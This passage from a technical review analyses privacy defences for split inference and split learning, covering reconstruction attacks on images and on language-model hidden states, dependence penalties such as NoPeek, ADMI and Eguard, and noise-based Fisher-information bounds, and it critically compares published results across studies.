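Xia and colleagues also tried splitting VGG11 after its first, second or third convolutional layer, and trained each version with CEM, noise and a simulated attacker. For each cut, they tried many noise levels and plotted accuracy against reconstruction error. CEM helped at all three cuts, but cutting after the third layer gave the best trade-off by a clear margin, with substantial protection and no loss of accuracy.

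In their later study of split points, Liu and colleagues used no dependence penalty, but reconstruction error on CIFAR-10 still varied widely with the depth of the cut. With VGG19, a deeper relative of VGG11, the decoder's error stayed below 0.02 up to layer 26, then reached 0.066 at layer 30 and 0.137 at layer 39. The last figure is about 13 dB by the conversion used for SiftFunnel, close to what a blank picture would get. The network classified about 91.5% of images correctly. A deep enough cut in a suitable network can therefore protect images better than SiftFunnel did at a shallow cut when the attacker used the server's features.

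The effect of depth varied between networks. In IR-152, a much deeper network with skip connections, the error stayed below 0.02 through block 48 of 51, and within some ranges going deeper even made reconstruction slightly easier. The error rose sharply at block 49, where the grid of features shrinks to 4 by 4. Liu and colleagues then strengthened the decoder with attention layers and enriched features. This raised PSNR by 1.9 dB at block 40, from 22.2 to 24.0, but by only 0.6 dB at block 50, from 17.2 to 17.9, so the protection at the deeper cut was not just due to a weak decoder.

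VGG19 reached the safer region with 2.5% of its parameters on the device, whereas networks like IR-152 would need more than 78%. For VGG19, the share of parameters understates the device's computation, because a convolutional layer reuses each weight at many positions in the image. Still, moving its cut from layer 26 to layer 30 halved the data to send and barely changed the time on the device. An engineer with a network like VGG19 may do better trying a deeper cut before adding a penalty, while one with IR-152 has little choice but to defend a shallow representation.

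The right depth also depends on the images. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with VGG19, the change came earlier for faces than for CIFAR-10, and later, around layer 43, for handwritten Japanese characters. An engineer would have to find the right depth again for each new task.

### Comparing results across studies

Errors from different papers can give the wrong ranking. SiftFunnel's server-side error of 0.0521 looks better for the defender than the 0.0355 of the best CIFAR-10 defence in Xia and colleagues' table. But the first figure adds up three colour channels. Per colour value it is 0.0174, so SiftFunnel's images were easier to reconstruct, at 17.6 dB compared with 14.5. PSNR removes the difference in units, but the experiments also differ in other ways:

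| CIFAR-10 experiment | Part on the device | Images for training the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| NoPeek | ResNet-18 into its second stage | 9,000 |
| InfoScissors | First layer of ResNet-18 | 40 |
| SiftFunnel | First residual block of ResNet-18, with added layers | About 10,000 |
| CEM | First two layers of VGG11 | 50,000, all from the classifier's training set |

Liu and colleagues also enlarged the photographs from 32 to 64 pixels a side. Enlarging adds no detail, so an encoder that halves the resolution once may lose very little of the original picture. InfoScissors also classified about 76% of CIFAR-10 images correctly in the original comparison but 88% in the retest, so a two-point loss in one may not be comparable to a two-point loss in the other.

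Distance correlations are also hard to compare. NoPeek's 0.22 and the 0.37 on handwritten digits come from different images and layers, and the ordinary estimate of distance correlation changes with batch size.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies if the defences have similar accuracy and face the strongest available attack. Distance correlation and ResSFL meet these conditions fairly well in Xia and colleagues' results. Most rows in the SiftFunnel comparison do not, because each defence appears at a single setting and their accuracies on CIFAR-10 range from 81.5% to 88.2%. Xia and colleagues plot accuracy against error at many noise levels, which is a better model for future tests.

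None of these studies ran a face recogniser on the reconstructed faces, so it is unknown whether one could still identify the person at SiftFunnel's 20.1 dB on FaceScrub or at the 16.8 dB of the best defence with CEM.

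## Penalties for text embeddings and divided language models

An attacker can sometimes reconstruct text exactly. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. An attacker with only a rough estimate of an embedding can pick the token whose embedding is closest, which is often the correct one, whereas an equally rough estimate of an image would give a blurry picture.

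The representation also has far more capacity than it needs to identify a token. Identifying one of the 32,000 tokens of LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model, takes at most 15 bits, but the model represents each token internally with 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) cites a proof that two different prompts almost never produce the same internal vector, or hidden state, in models of this kind, so an undefended hidden state contains the whole prompt.

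An attacker with a copy of the encoder can recover the prompt one token at a time. In these models, each hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, and in split inference the server receives one hidden state per token. The attacker can therefore try every token in the first position, keep the one whose hidden state matches, and move on to the next position. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so recovering a 32-token prompt takes at most about 1.6 million trials.

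Splitting the model at a deeper layer may not help much either. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a classifier to recover input tokens from LLaMA-2-7B's hidden states. It identified 84.7% of the tokens in medical texts after four layers and 81.1% after sixteen.

A penalty needs gradients, but token IDs have none, so defenders penalise a continuous stand-in for the text. Token embeddings $E$ work well because they are a function of the text $X$, and the representation $Z$ depends on the text only through them, so $I(X;Z)=I(E;Z)$. A compressed version of the text is a worse choice because $Z$ can share less information with it than with the full text.

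### Measuring recovered text

The strictest measure is exact match, the share of texts that an attacker recovers without a mistake. Token accuracy is the share of positions with the right token. Recall is the share of the original's tokens that appear in the reconstruction, precision is the share of the reconstruction's tokens that appear in the original, and F1 combines the two. BLEU compares short runs of words, so it also depends on word order. Rouge-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

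All of these can miss a paraphrase. *TextCrafter* (2025) says an attacker's goal can be to recover a sentence with the same meaning as the original, but suggests measuring success with BLEU or token F1. In one example, Noorbakhsh and colleagues counted "Good" as protected in an airline review that said "Good service", although the attacker had recovered "nice service".

BERTScore and BLEURT use language models to compare meaning, but their scores need a baseline. *From Prompts to Responses* gives one for Llama3.2-3B, a small language model, answering questions about company finances. The scores below cover prompts and answers together. MID is the information-bottleneck defence from the image experiments, and ADMI is a newer defence that builds on it.

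| | Named entities (F1) | BERTScore | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.868 | 0.977 | 0.739 | 0.868 |
| MID | 0.236 | 0.807 | 0.299 | 0.167 |
| ADMI | 0.057 | 0.753 | 0.148 | 0.017 |
| Random text | 0.003 | 0.746 | 0.109 | 0.000 |

ADMI's BERTScore of 0.753 is only slightly above the 0.746 that random text gets, so it is not evidence of a serious leak. Entity recovery is closer to what users care about, since names are often what they most want to hide.

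### Eguard

*Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proposed Eguard, a defense for databases that store one embedding per text. Search software compares these embeddings to find relevant documents, but anyone who steals them can try to reconstruct the texts.

Eguard passes each embedding $e$ through a transformer network, which outputs a protected embedding $e'$ of the same length. A separate autoencoder, trained beforehand on unlabelled text, compresses the original text into a vector. One part of the loss estimates the mutual information between that vector and $e'$, and another keeps $e'$ useful for its intended tasks. Because the vector is a compressed version of the text, a low mutual-information estimate does not limit what $e'$ reveals about the full text.

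The printed equations also have the wrong sign. They maximise the information that $e'$ carries about the text and minimise the information it carries about the task labels, which is the opposite of the stated aim. The results suggest that the code did not implement the equations as printed, but the equations do not specify the estimator, so it is unclear exactly what Eguard minimised.

The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, trained to reconstruct text from its embedding. These results are percentages for embeddings from T5, an older language model. DPForward is a defence that adds random noise.

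| | Sentiment | Logical inference | Question retrieval | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score, no defence | 94.3 | 81.4 | 96.9 | 39.6 |
| Task score, DPForward | 60.7 | 46.9 | 48.9 | 19.4 |
| Task score, Eguard | 93.8 | 81.8 | 96.7 | 38.3 |
| Attacker's F1, no defence | 93.9 | 96.5 | 98.2 | 95.2 |
| Attacker's F1, DPForward | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.7 | 21.5 |
| Attacker's F1, Eguard | 4.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

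Eguard appears to stop the attack while leaving the embeddings almost as useful, and it did about as well on embeddings from OpenAI's commercial models. But the attacker's scores are suspiciously low. In *ALGEN* (2025), a random baseline reached a Rouge-L of 6.6% on the same sentiment data, so its token F1 would be at least 6.6% if both metrics use the same tokens. The attacker on Eguard may therefore have done worse than one who ignored the embedding, like the image attackers who did worse than a blank picture.

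The summaries are stronger evidence of leakage. A decoder given only the protected embedding produced summaries almost as good as those from the original embedding, so the protected embedding must still contain much of what the text was about. An attacker could train the same decoder and read the summaries.

Liu and colleagues also tried stronger attackers on the sentiment task. One trained on protected embeddings from all the datasets and reached an F1 of about 6%. Another trained a network to turn $e'$ back into $e$ and recovered fewer than 8% of tokens. These results support Eguard, but they don't resolve the conflict with the summaries. Eguard also protected less well, and lowered task accuracy more, on embeddings from a model it had not trained on.

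### ADMI and the two ends of a language model

A chatbot's answer can be as private as the prompt, so in the set-up for ADMI, published in June 2026, the user's device keeps the first four layers of the model (the head) and the last four (the tail). The server runs the layers between them (the body), which gives it access to the outputs of the head and the body but not to the finished answer.

ADMI protects the prompt with the noise module, which turns the head's output $H$ into $H'$, which the server receives. The penalty is the fixed-prior upper bound on $I(E;H')$. The server computes the body's output from $H'$ alone, so that output contains no more information about the prompt than $H'$ does.

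The answer needs separate protection. Fine-tuning usually changes the tail only a little, so an attacker can feed the body's output into the original, public tail and read off most of the answer. *From Prompts to Responses* calls this model completion. ADMI discourages it with a second regulariser,

$$\mathcal{L}_D=\frac{1}{\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(M_t(T),M_t'(T)\big)},$$

where $T$ is the body's output, $M_t$ the original tail and $M_t'$ the fine-tuned one. The loss falls as the two tails' predictions move apart. This is not a dependence penalty, since it makes the public tail misread $T$ without directly removing information from it.

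For the first two epochs of training, the device sends no gradients to the server. An adapter on the device also passes information from the clean $H$ to the tail, which makes up for some of what the noise destroyed. After these two epochs, the whole model trains with both regularisers.

The main attack, PIDI, uses model completion to guess the answer and a network trained on 50 example texts to guess the prompt. It then adjusts the guessed embeddings, 50 tokens at a time, until the original head reproduces the observed representation. The study also tested model completion alone and BiSR, an older attack that searches without dividing the text. The table covers four of the nine combinations of model and dataset and gives the highest BLEU score among the three attacks, because a user has to worry about whichever works best.

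| Model and texts | Prompt: none | MID | ADMI | Answer: none | MID | ADMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, finance | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Llama3-8B, medical | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, medical | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

MID did as well as ADMI on prompts. ADMI did better on answers, keeping BLEU below 0.04 in seven of the nine combinations, but it largely failed in the other two (the last two rows). The study's main comparison uses only PIDI, which makes some defences look better than they were. For example, on the finance answers with MID, PIDI scored 0.31 but model completion alone scored 0.79, so PIDI's search had apparently made a good first guess worse.

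ADMI had little effect on the quality of the finance answers. Llama3.2-3B's METEOR score, which measures how closely its answers match reference answers, fell from 0.560 to 0.516. The defence slowed the two larger models by 18% and 25%.

The low prompt scores don't establish that $H'$ hides the prompt. The attacker had the original head but not the fine-tuned head or the noise module, so the search tried to match $H'$ using a network that had not produced it. The search could fail even if $H'$ contained the whole prompt.

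An earlier benchmark makes this more likely. *VFLAIR-LLM* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared defences for split language models. On two tasks with BERT, a small text classifier, MID took the top six places, each with a different penalty weight from 0.00001 to 0.5. On one task, the score that combines accuracy with resistance to inversion was 0.945 at the smallest weight and 0.946 at the largest. A penalty with a weight of 0.00001 should remove very little information, so the inserted module itself probably disrupted the attacks. The benchmark is not independent support for ADMI, because all three people who wrote the ADMI paper also worked on the benchmark.

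### Testing with a fresh attacker

Noorbakhsh and colleagues, also in June 2026, assumed an attacker with more knowledge. Their defence puts an adapter after each of the first four layers. Each adapter compresses every token's vector to as few as 256 numbers, then expands it again. The device trains the adapters against a classifier meant to identify each token, while a second loss keeps the model good at predicting the next token.

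The adapter replaces the layer's output $h$, whereas many adapters add a correction $\delta(h)$ to it. Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that if $\delta(h)$ always changes by less than $h$ does, different values of $h$ always give different values of $h+\delta(h)$, so the sum contains all the information in $h$. Additive adapters lowered the training classifier's accuracy to about 50%, but a new classifier trained on the finished system recovered more than 85% of tokens.

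Compressing the vector does not guarantee that information is lost either. Even at 8 bits each, 256 numbers can hold 2,048 bits, far more than the 15 needed to identify a token, so the penalty has to remove the information. The penalty is described as an upper bound on mutual information, but the classifier's cross-entropy gives only a lower bound, because a better classifier might extract more information.

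The table shows the share of tokens that a fresh classifier recovers from LLaMA-2-7B, followed by the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token. The adapters use 256 numbers and a penalty weight of 0.5.

| | Airline reviews | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.4% / 32.9 | 85.1% / 17.3 | 94.7% / 10.0 |
| NoPeek | 81.7% / 258.6 | 75.5% / 35.5 | 92.5% / 67.4 |
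| Adapters | 63.4% / 90.1 | 53.7% / 60.1 | 53.8% / 11.9 |

The adapters' row uses the study's main results rather than its comparison of defences, which lists about 51% for all three datasets. Those figures match the results of the classifier used in training, not a fresh one. At a penalty weight of 0.9, the training classifier recovered 12.5% of medical tokens, while a fresh one recovered 34.8%.

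NoPeek's distance correlation penalty removed little information and made the model much worse at prediction. This evidence is thin because it covers only one setting on one model. The model's original layers were also frozen, so the penalty had little to change. None of these text studies included an HSIC penalty in its comparisons.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues also use Fano's inequality to bound the chance of recovering a whole prompt by $(I+1)/\log_2|\mathcal{X}^n|$, where $|\mathcal{X}^n|$ is the number of possible token sequences of length $n$. This assumes that every sequence is equally likely, but real text is much more predictable. A perplexity of 10 on legal text means about 3.3 bits per token, or 106 bits for 32 tokens, whereas 32 random tokens carry 479 bits. An attacker who learns all 106 bits always recovers the text, but the formula puts their chance of success at 22% at most.

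### Retrieving candidates or training an inverter

Adding noise without a penalty is the simplest alternative, and it can appear effective against a weak attack. In *ALGEN*, moderate noise on T5 embeddings cut the attacker's Rouge-L from 25.1% to 12.1% and lowered accuracy by only two points. But Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* that an attacker who accounts for the noise can still recover sensitive text without ever seeing a clean embedding.

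In May 2026, Bell tested 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise on hidden states from five language models. The attacker searched a list of 50,000 candidate prompts for the one whose hidden state best matched the noisy vector. No setting preserved the model's original next-token prediction at least half the time while limiting the attacker to finding the right prompt at most half the time.

The result depended heavily on how the attacker measured a match. One kind of noise affected only 128 directions, chosen because they separate prompts well but matter little to the model's predictions. On Mistral-7B, an attacker using ordinary distance found the right prompt 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for other noise that did similar damage to the predictions. An attacker who knew the noise covariance $\Sigma$ instead ranked each candidate $h_c$ by

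$$(\tilde h-h_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\tilde h-h_c),$$

where $\tilde h$ is the noisy vector and a small constant added to $\Sigma$ makes the inverse exist. This gives little weight to the noisy directions. The attacker then found the right prompt every time, because all the other directions were clean.

Bell also trained decoders to write out the prompt from a single hidden state of GPT-2 Small. The same 128-direction noise was the best defence: the strongest decoder recovered only 1.7% of tokens. Noise designed to resist the covariance-aware search was the worst, at 7.3%. A defence can therefore rank first against one attacker and last against another, but this evidence is tentative because the perfect retrieval result came from a different model and the decoders recovered only about 8% of tokens even without noise.

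A decoder given one hidden state per token, as a server is in split inference, was far stronger. It exactly recovered 94% of undefended 32-token prompts. Equal noise in every direction reduced this to 22.6%, and noise scaled to each feature's effect on the predictions reduced it to zero. Bell did not report this decoder's results against the 128-direction noise, so it is unknown whether the reversal would hold.

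Bell's closest test of a dependence penalty trained a noisy bottleneck with the same kind of fixed-prior term as ADMI, plus a term to make it resist retrieval. None of the 44 settings met both the utility and privacy targets. The setting with the best utility preserved the model's prediction 41.5% of the time, but the attacker retrieved every prompt. One of the most private settings cut retrieval to 2.2% but preserved the prediction only 7% of the time. These results do not contradict ADMI's better ones, because Bell left GPT-2 frozen and used a small encoder and decoder, whereas ADMI fine-tunes the language model around its noise module. ADMI also was not tested against a retrieval attack.

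Eguard and the adapters are more exposed to retrieval because they add no noise. An attacker with a copy of the defence can run a guess through it, and a correct guess reproduces the observed vector almost exactly. Against the adapters, the attacker doesn't need a list of likely prompts, because the token-by-token search still works unless the adapters give different tokens nearly the same output. Noorbakhsh and colleagues tested classifiers and an optimisation attack, but not this search, so a white-box attacker might recover far more than the roughly 54% of medical and legal tokens that their fresh classifier recovered.

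## Whether a low dependence score prevents reconstruction

The argument for these penalties has three premises:

1. The score on a training batch tracks the true dependence between $X$ and $Z$.
2. Low dependence means a high reconstruction error for every attacker.
3. The encoder that the defender trained and scored is the one on the user's device.

If all three held, a low score at the end of training would be enough to protect the user.

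Errors in batch scores are the easiest problem to fix. Small batches inflate the ordinary distance correlation, but corrected centring removes most of this bias. Training a new critic can reveal that a mutual-information estimate is too low. But a more accurate score does not help if an attacker can recover the input exactly despite low dependence. With distance correlation, this can happen even when the defender knows the population value.

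### A faint copy of the input

Suppose again that a pixel $X$ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 with equal probability. The server's task is to tell whether the pixel is strong ($\pm2$, label $Y=1$) or weak ($\pm1$, label $Y=0$). The encoder sends two features,

$$Z=(cY,\ \varepsilon X),$$

where $c$ is the strength of the label signal and $\varepsilon$ is the much smaller strength of a copy of the pixel. With $c=1$, the population values are:

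| $\varepsilon$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance correlation | 0.992 | 0.402 | 0.205 | 0.188 | 0.186 |
| Attacker's smallest squared error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The distance between two representations is $\sqrt{c^2(y-y')^2+\varepsilon^2(x-x')^2}$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the label accounts for almost all of this distance, so the score approaches the distance correlation between $X$ and $Y$. But the attacker can still recover the pixel exactly by dividing the second feature by $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, the score is within 0.002 of the score for an encoder that sends only the label, and that encoder would leave the attacker with an error of 2.5.

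Floating-point numbers have about the same relative precision whether they are large or small, so multiplying a feature by 0.001 loses almost no information. Shrinking a feature protects it only if there is noise that does not shrink with it. For example, if the device adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both features and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the server can still read the label almost without error, but the attacker's error rises from zero to about 2.4. At $\varepsilon=1$ the same noise would barely hinder the attacker.

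Training could in principle reduce $\varepsilon$ to zero, which would remove the pixel, but the incentive to do so is weak once $\varepsilon$ is small. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0.01 lowers the score by 0.79, while reducing it from 0.01 to zero lowers the score by only 0.02. If the faint copy helps the task even slightly, the encoder may keep it.

Squared correlation would detect this leak because it rescales each feature separately, so it equals 1 for the pixel and its faint copy at any $\varepsilon$ above zero. A defender who uses distance correlation can get a similar benefit by rescaling every feature to variance 1 before computing the score. The rescaled score would still miss a faint signal in the difference between two features, as in the earlier example with $X+N$ and $N$.

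### Generative attacks on NoPeek

Real networks trained with NoPeek show a possible sign of this problem. Lei and colleagues found that the trial image's features were much closer to the target's during their diffusion attack's search than in undefended models. One would expect this if the penalty had shrunk the differences between images' features without removing them, but it could have other causes.

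The attack still worked. The table shows results for CLIP, cut after the last of its twelve layers. Similarity measures how closely the features that DINO, a separate vision network, computes from the reconstruction match those it computes from the original. Identical images score 1.

| NoPeek penalty weight | None | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 79.9% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 77.9% |
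| Similarity, diffusion attack | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Similarity, best older attack | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Testing only the older attacks would have made NoPeek look much more effective. On DINOv2, the strongest penalty lowered the diffusion attack's similarity only from 0.95 to 0.91. Lei and colleagues used 30 images, and the attack took about half an hour for each. They applied the penalty only while fine-tuning pretrained models, whereas NoPeek's designers trained with it from the start, so the test may understate how effective the penalty can be.

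NoPeek had a larger effect on faces in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The attack searches the internal layers of a face generator for a face whose features match the observed ones. On a ResNet-18 with an early cut, NoPeek lowered the reconstructions' PSNR from 33.1 to 22.4 dB and their SSIM from 0.945 to 0.785. Two other defences left PSNR above 29 dB. Qiu and colleagues conclude that NoPeek remains effective "to some extent", but they do not report how much it reduced accuracy.

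Both attacks need a copy of the encoder. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) describes a passive server in split learning that has none. It trains a substitute encoder on public images until its outputs resemble the client's representations, then trains a decoder on the substitute. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with 5,000 public images:

| Defence | Accuracy | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
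| None | 71.25% | 22.19 | 0.830 |
| Distance correlation, weight 0.2 | 70.91% | 17.91 | 0.692 |
| Distance correlation, weight 0.8 | 69.72% | 15.40 | 0.563 |
| Noise, scale 1 | 74.39% | 17.29 | 0.640 |
| Noise, scale 5 | 70.62% | 14.35 | 0.394 |

The penalty removed much of the colour but left the structure of the pictures. Plain noise did better, since each noise setting in the table gave higher accuracy and worse reconstructions than the penalty setting closest to it in PSNR.

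NoPeek therefore made reconstruction worse in all three studies but did not prevent it. A stronger attack may be possible. Lei and colleagues compared features by angle and Qiu and colleagues by ordinary distance, so faint features had little effect on either search. An adaptive attacker could give those features more weight, as Bell's covariance-aware search did with noisy text representations.

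### When the server controls the training signal

In split learning, the client computes the penalty itself but depends on the server for the rest of the gradient. In *Unleashing the Tiger*, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) showed that a malicious server can exploit this by replacing the gradients for the agreed task with ones that steer the encoder towards representations the server can invert. The client exposes its training images even though it follows the protocol throughout.

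The penalty works against the signal the server sends, and the result depends only on their relative strength. On handwritten digits, a penalty weight of 100 did not affect the attack. The defence worked only at weights so high that the network could hardly learn any task, and the server overcame even those by strengthening its signal. Pasquini and colleagues add that a server could steer the network towards representations that have low distance correlation with the images but are still easy to invert. The penalty would then no longer oppose the attack, and the client would see a low dependence score even though the server could reconstruct the images.

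A client can limit the size of the gradients it accepts, but this also weakens the training signal from an honest server. Pasquini and colleagues expected the attack to be hard to detect because the client never sees the whole network. In a later paper, *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, a detection method caught the attack early enough for the client to stop training before the images leaked. The method checks the returned gradients for unusual patterns, which passive attacks don't produce.

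Split inference avoids the problem if someone the user trusts trains the encoder, but often the company that runs the server also supplies the encoder. A technically skilled user could measure the distance correlation between their own photographs and the encoder's output, but the faint-copy example shows that a low score would not rule out reconstruction. The user would also have to repeat the test after every update to the encoder.

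### Noise with a calculated scale

Deng and colleagues point out that penalties alone do not provably limit what an attacker can recover. The alternative is to choose a minimum acceptable reconstruction error and calculate how much noise guarantees it.

Suppose the device adds independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each feature. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the encoder at image $x$, the table of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel. The Fisher information matrix is

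$$I(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}J^{\top}J .$$

Fisher information measures how strongly a small change in each pixel shifts the distribution of $Z$. For the single feature $\varepsilon X$ it equals $\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$, so it measures the strength of the faint copy relative to the noise, which distance correlation does not do.

In 2023 Maeng and colleagues introduced dFIL, the average of the diagonal entries:

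$$\mathrm{dFIL}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,I(x)}{d}.$$

An attack is unbiased if, for every image, its reconstructions average out to that image over repeated draws of the noise. The Cramér-Rao inequality says that the covariance of such reconstructions is at least $I(x)^{-1}$. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the eigenvalues of $I(x)$, then

$$\frac1d\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat x-x\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac1d\sum_i\frac1{\lambda_i}\;\ge\;\frac{d}{\sum_i\lambda_i}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{dFIL}},$$

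because the average of reciprocals is at least the reciprocal of the average. To guarantee an error of 0.05, the defender sets dFIL to 20 and solves for the noise:

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(J^{\top}J)}{d\cdot\mathrm{dFIL}}}.$$

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, proposed FSInfo, which measures how certain the strongest unbiased attacker can be. The noise rule that Deng and colleagues give corresponds to

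$$\mathrm{FSInfo}=\frac{1}{2d}\ln\det I(x)-\frac12\ln(2\pi e),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\det(J^{\top}J)^{1/2d}}{e^{\mathrm{FSInfo}}\sqrt{2\pi e}} .$$

A lower FSInfo means less leakage. The guaranteed minimum error is $e^{-2\,\mathrm{FSInfo}}/(2\pi e)$, which equals one divided by the geometric mean of the eigenvalues. This is never lower than the dFIL guarantee, which uses the arithmetic mean.

The restriction to unbiased attackers is a serious limitation. For two independent Gaussian pixels of variance 1, with Fisher information eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, the guaranteed error is about 0.02 from dFIL, 1 from FSInfo and 50 from the full Cramér-Rao inequality. An attacker who reads the first pixel and guesses the average for the second has an error of about 0.5, half the FSInfo bound. The theorem does not cover this attack because guessing the average is a biased strategy. It also does not cover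 attacks that use knowledge of natural images, including the generative attacks on NoPeek.

If the encoder's output does not depend on one of the pixels, the determinant is zero and the FSInfo formula sets the noise to zero, which removes the protection. This is consistent with the theorem, since no unbiased attack can recover that pixel. But a real attacker would guess it and recover the other pixels from the noiseless features.

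### Bounds for attackers who know what images look like

Maeng and colleagues also proved a bound that covers biased attackers, by adding a term for what the attacker knows in advance. Let $p(x)$ be the density of images and

$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\ln p(X)\,\nabla\ln p(X)^{\top}\big].$$

$S$ is large in directions where images vary little and an attacker can guess well without seeing $z$. The error of any attack is then at least $d/(\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\,I(X)+\mathrm{tr}\,S)$. In August 2026, Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, tightened this to

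$$\frac1d\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat X-X\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}\Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[I(X)]+S\big)^{-1}\Big).$$

The older formula adds the eigenvalues and then inverts the sum, so a single exposed direction can make the guarantee tiny. The new one inverts each eigenvalue before adding. In the two-pixel example, the older bound gives 0.02 and the new one gives 0.5, which is exactly what the best attacker achieves.

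The new bound also handles the faint copy correctly. Suppose the pixel is Gaussian with variance 2.5, so that $S=0.4$, and the device sends $\varepsilon X$ with noise of standard deviation 0.1:

| $\varepsilon$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed error, unbiased attackers only | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Guaranteed error, all attackers | 0.01 | 0.71 | 2.44 |
| Guaranteed error without noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

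For encoders that add no noise, Hwang and colleagues prove a separate bound. Let the columns of $U$ span the directions in image space that $\mathbb{E}[J^{\top}J]$ maps to zero, meaning that moving an image slightly in those directions never changes $z$. Then

$$\frac1d\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat X-X\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}\big((U^{\top}SU)^{-1}\big).$$

The guarantee is zero if there are no such directions. It therefore doesn't count the information lost when an encoder discards different details from different images.

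In practice, Hwang and colleagues treat a direction as discarded if its eigenvalue is below one ten-thousandth of the largest. This gave higher bounds, which still held in their tests. But an eigenvalue is a squared strength, so the cut-off excludes any signal less than a hundredth as strong as the strongest one. A faint copy at $\varepsilon=0.001$ could count as discarded even though the attacker can recover it exactly, so the noise-free result with this cut-off is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

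The noisy bound holds even if the attacker knows the encoder and the distribution of images and has unlimited computing power. But like the earlier information bounds, it covers only one noisy message per image and only the average error over images.

The guarantee also depends on how accurately $S$ is estimated, which Hwang and colleagues do with a public diffusion model. The theorem needs a smooth density, which photographs do not have, so the researchers add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each image before encoding it. The bound then applies to the noisy image. An attacker who recovered the original photograph perfectly would have an error of 0.01 against the noisy version, so a guaranteed error of 0.01 or less does not protect the photograph.

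In Hwang and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, no attack's error fell below the bounds. With Gaussian data and linear encoders, the best attack matched the squared-error bound exactly. For deeper, trained encoders, the attackers' errors were often well above it, either because the bound was loose or the attacks were weak. Hwang and colleagues also derived a bound for LPIPS, the perceptual measure, but that bound hardly changed as encoders compressed the image more strongly.

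### InfoDecom's combination of penalty and noise

Calculated noise can ruin accuracy when the encoder is shallow, because most of the image is still in $z$ and needs protection. Deng and colleagues designed InfoDecom to remove information first, so that less noise is necessary. It has three steps:

1. Convert the image into frequencies in 8-by-8 blocks, as JPEG compression does, and drop the strongest low-frequency coefficients, which carry most of what people see.
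2. Train the encoder with the simplified penalty derived from CLUB, which pulls the representations of different images together.
3. Add Gaussian noise with the scale that the FSInfo formula gives for a chosen target.

Because this noise shrinks along with the features, the penalty can help only by changing the relative strengths of different signals.

Deng and colleagues cut ResNet-18 after its first convolutional layer and compared InfoDecom with NoPeek, noise set by dFIL, noise set by FSInfo alone, and Shredder, a method that learns its noise. They report that InfoDecom gave the best trade-off between accuracy and reconstruction error on CIFAR-10 and on the face images in CelebA. They tested every method against a standard decoder attack. A generative attacker might do better, because it could infer much of the missing low-frequency content from the remaining edges and textures.

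The guarantee did not hold for this decoder. Deng and colleagues scaled pixels to lie between −1 and 1, where a blank picture has an error of about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. The table compares the decoder's error with the error that each FSInfo target implies:

| FSInfo target | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied minimum error | 0.16 | 0.43 | 1.18 | 3.20 |
| Decoder's error | 0.0837 | 0.0843 | 0.0874 | 0.0878 |
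| Classification accuracy | 73.6% | 73.3% | 71.6% | 68.7% |

The implied minimum error rises twentyfold across the table, while the decoder's error rises by 5%. The theorem does not apply to a trained decoder, because a trained decoder is biased, and at the three lower targets even a blank picture has a lower error than the supposed minimum. InfoDecom also approximates the Jacobian calculation to save time, which may have made the noise too weak. Even with this shortcut, processing one face took 6.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.26 for the plain encoder.

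The penalty did little to prevent reconstruction. When Deng and colleagues removed it from the default version, the decoder's error fell only from 0.0843 to 0.0835, and accuracy rose from 73.3% to 74.5%. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 60 increased the error by 8% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. Removing 23 of the 64 frequency coefficients instead of 10 worked better, raising the error to 0.150 and lowering accuracy to 69.1%.

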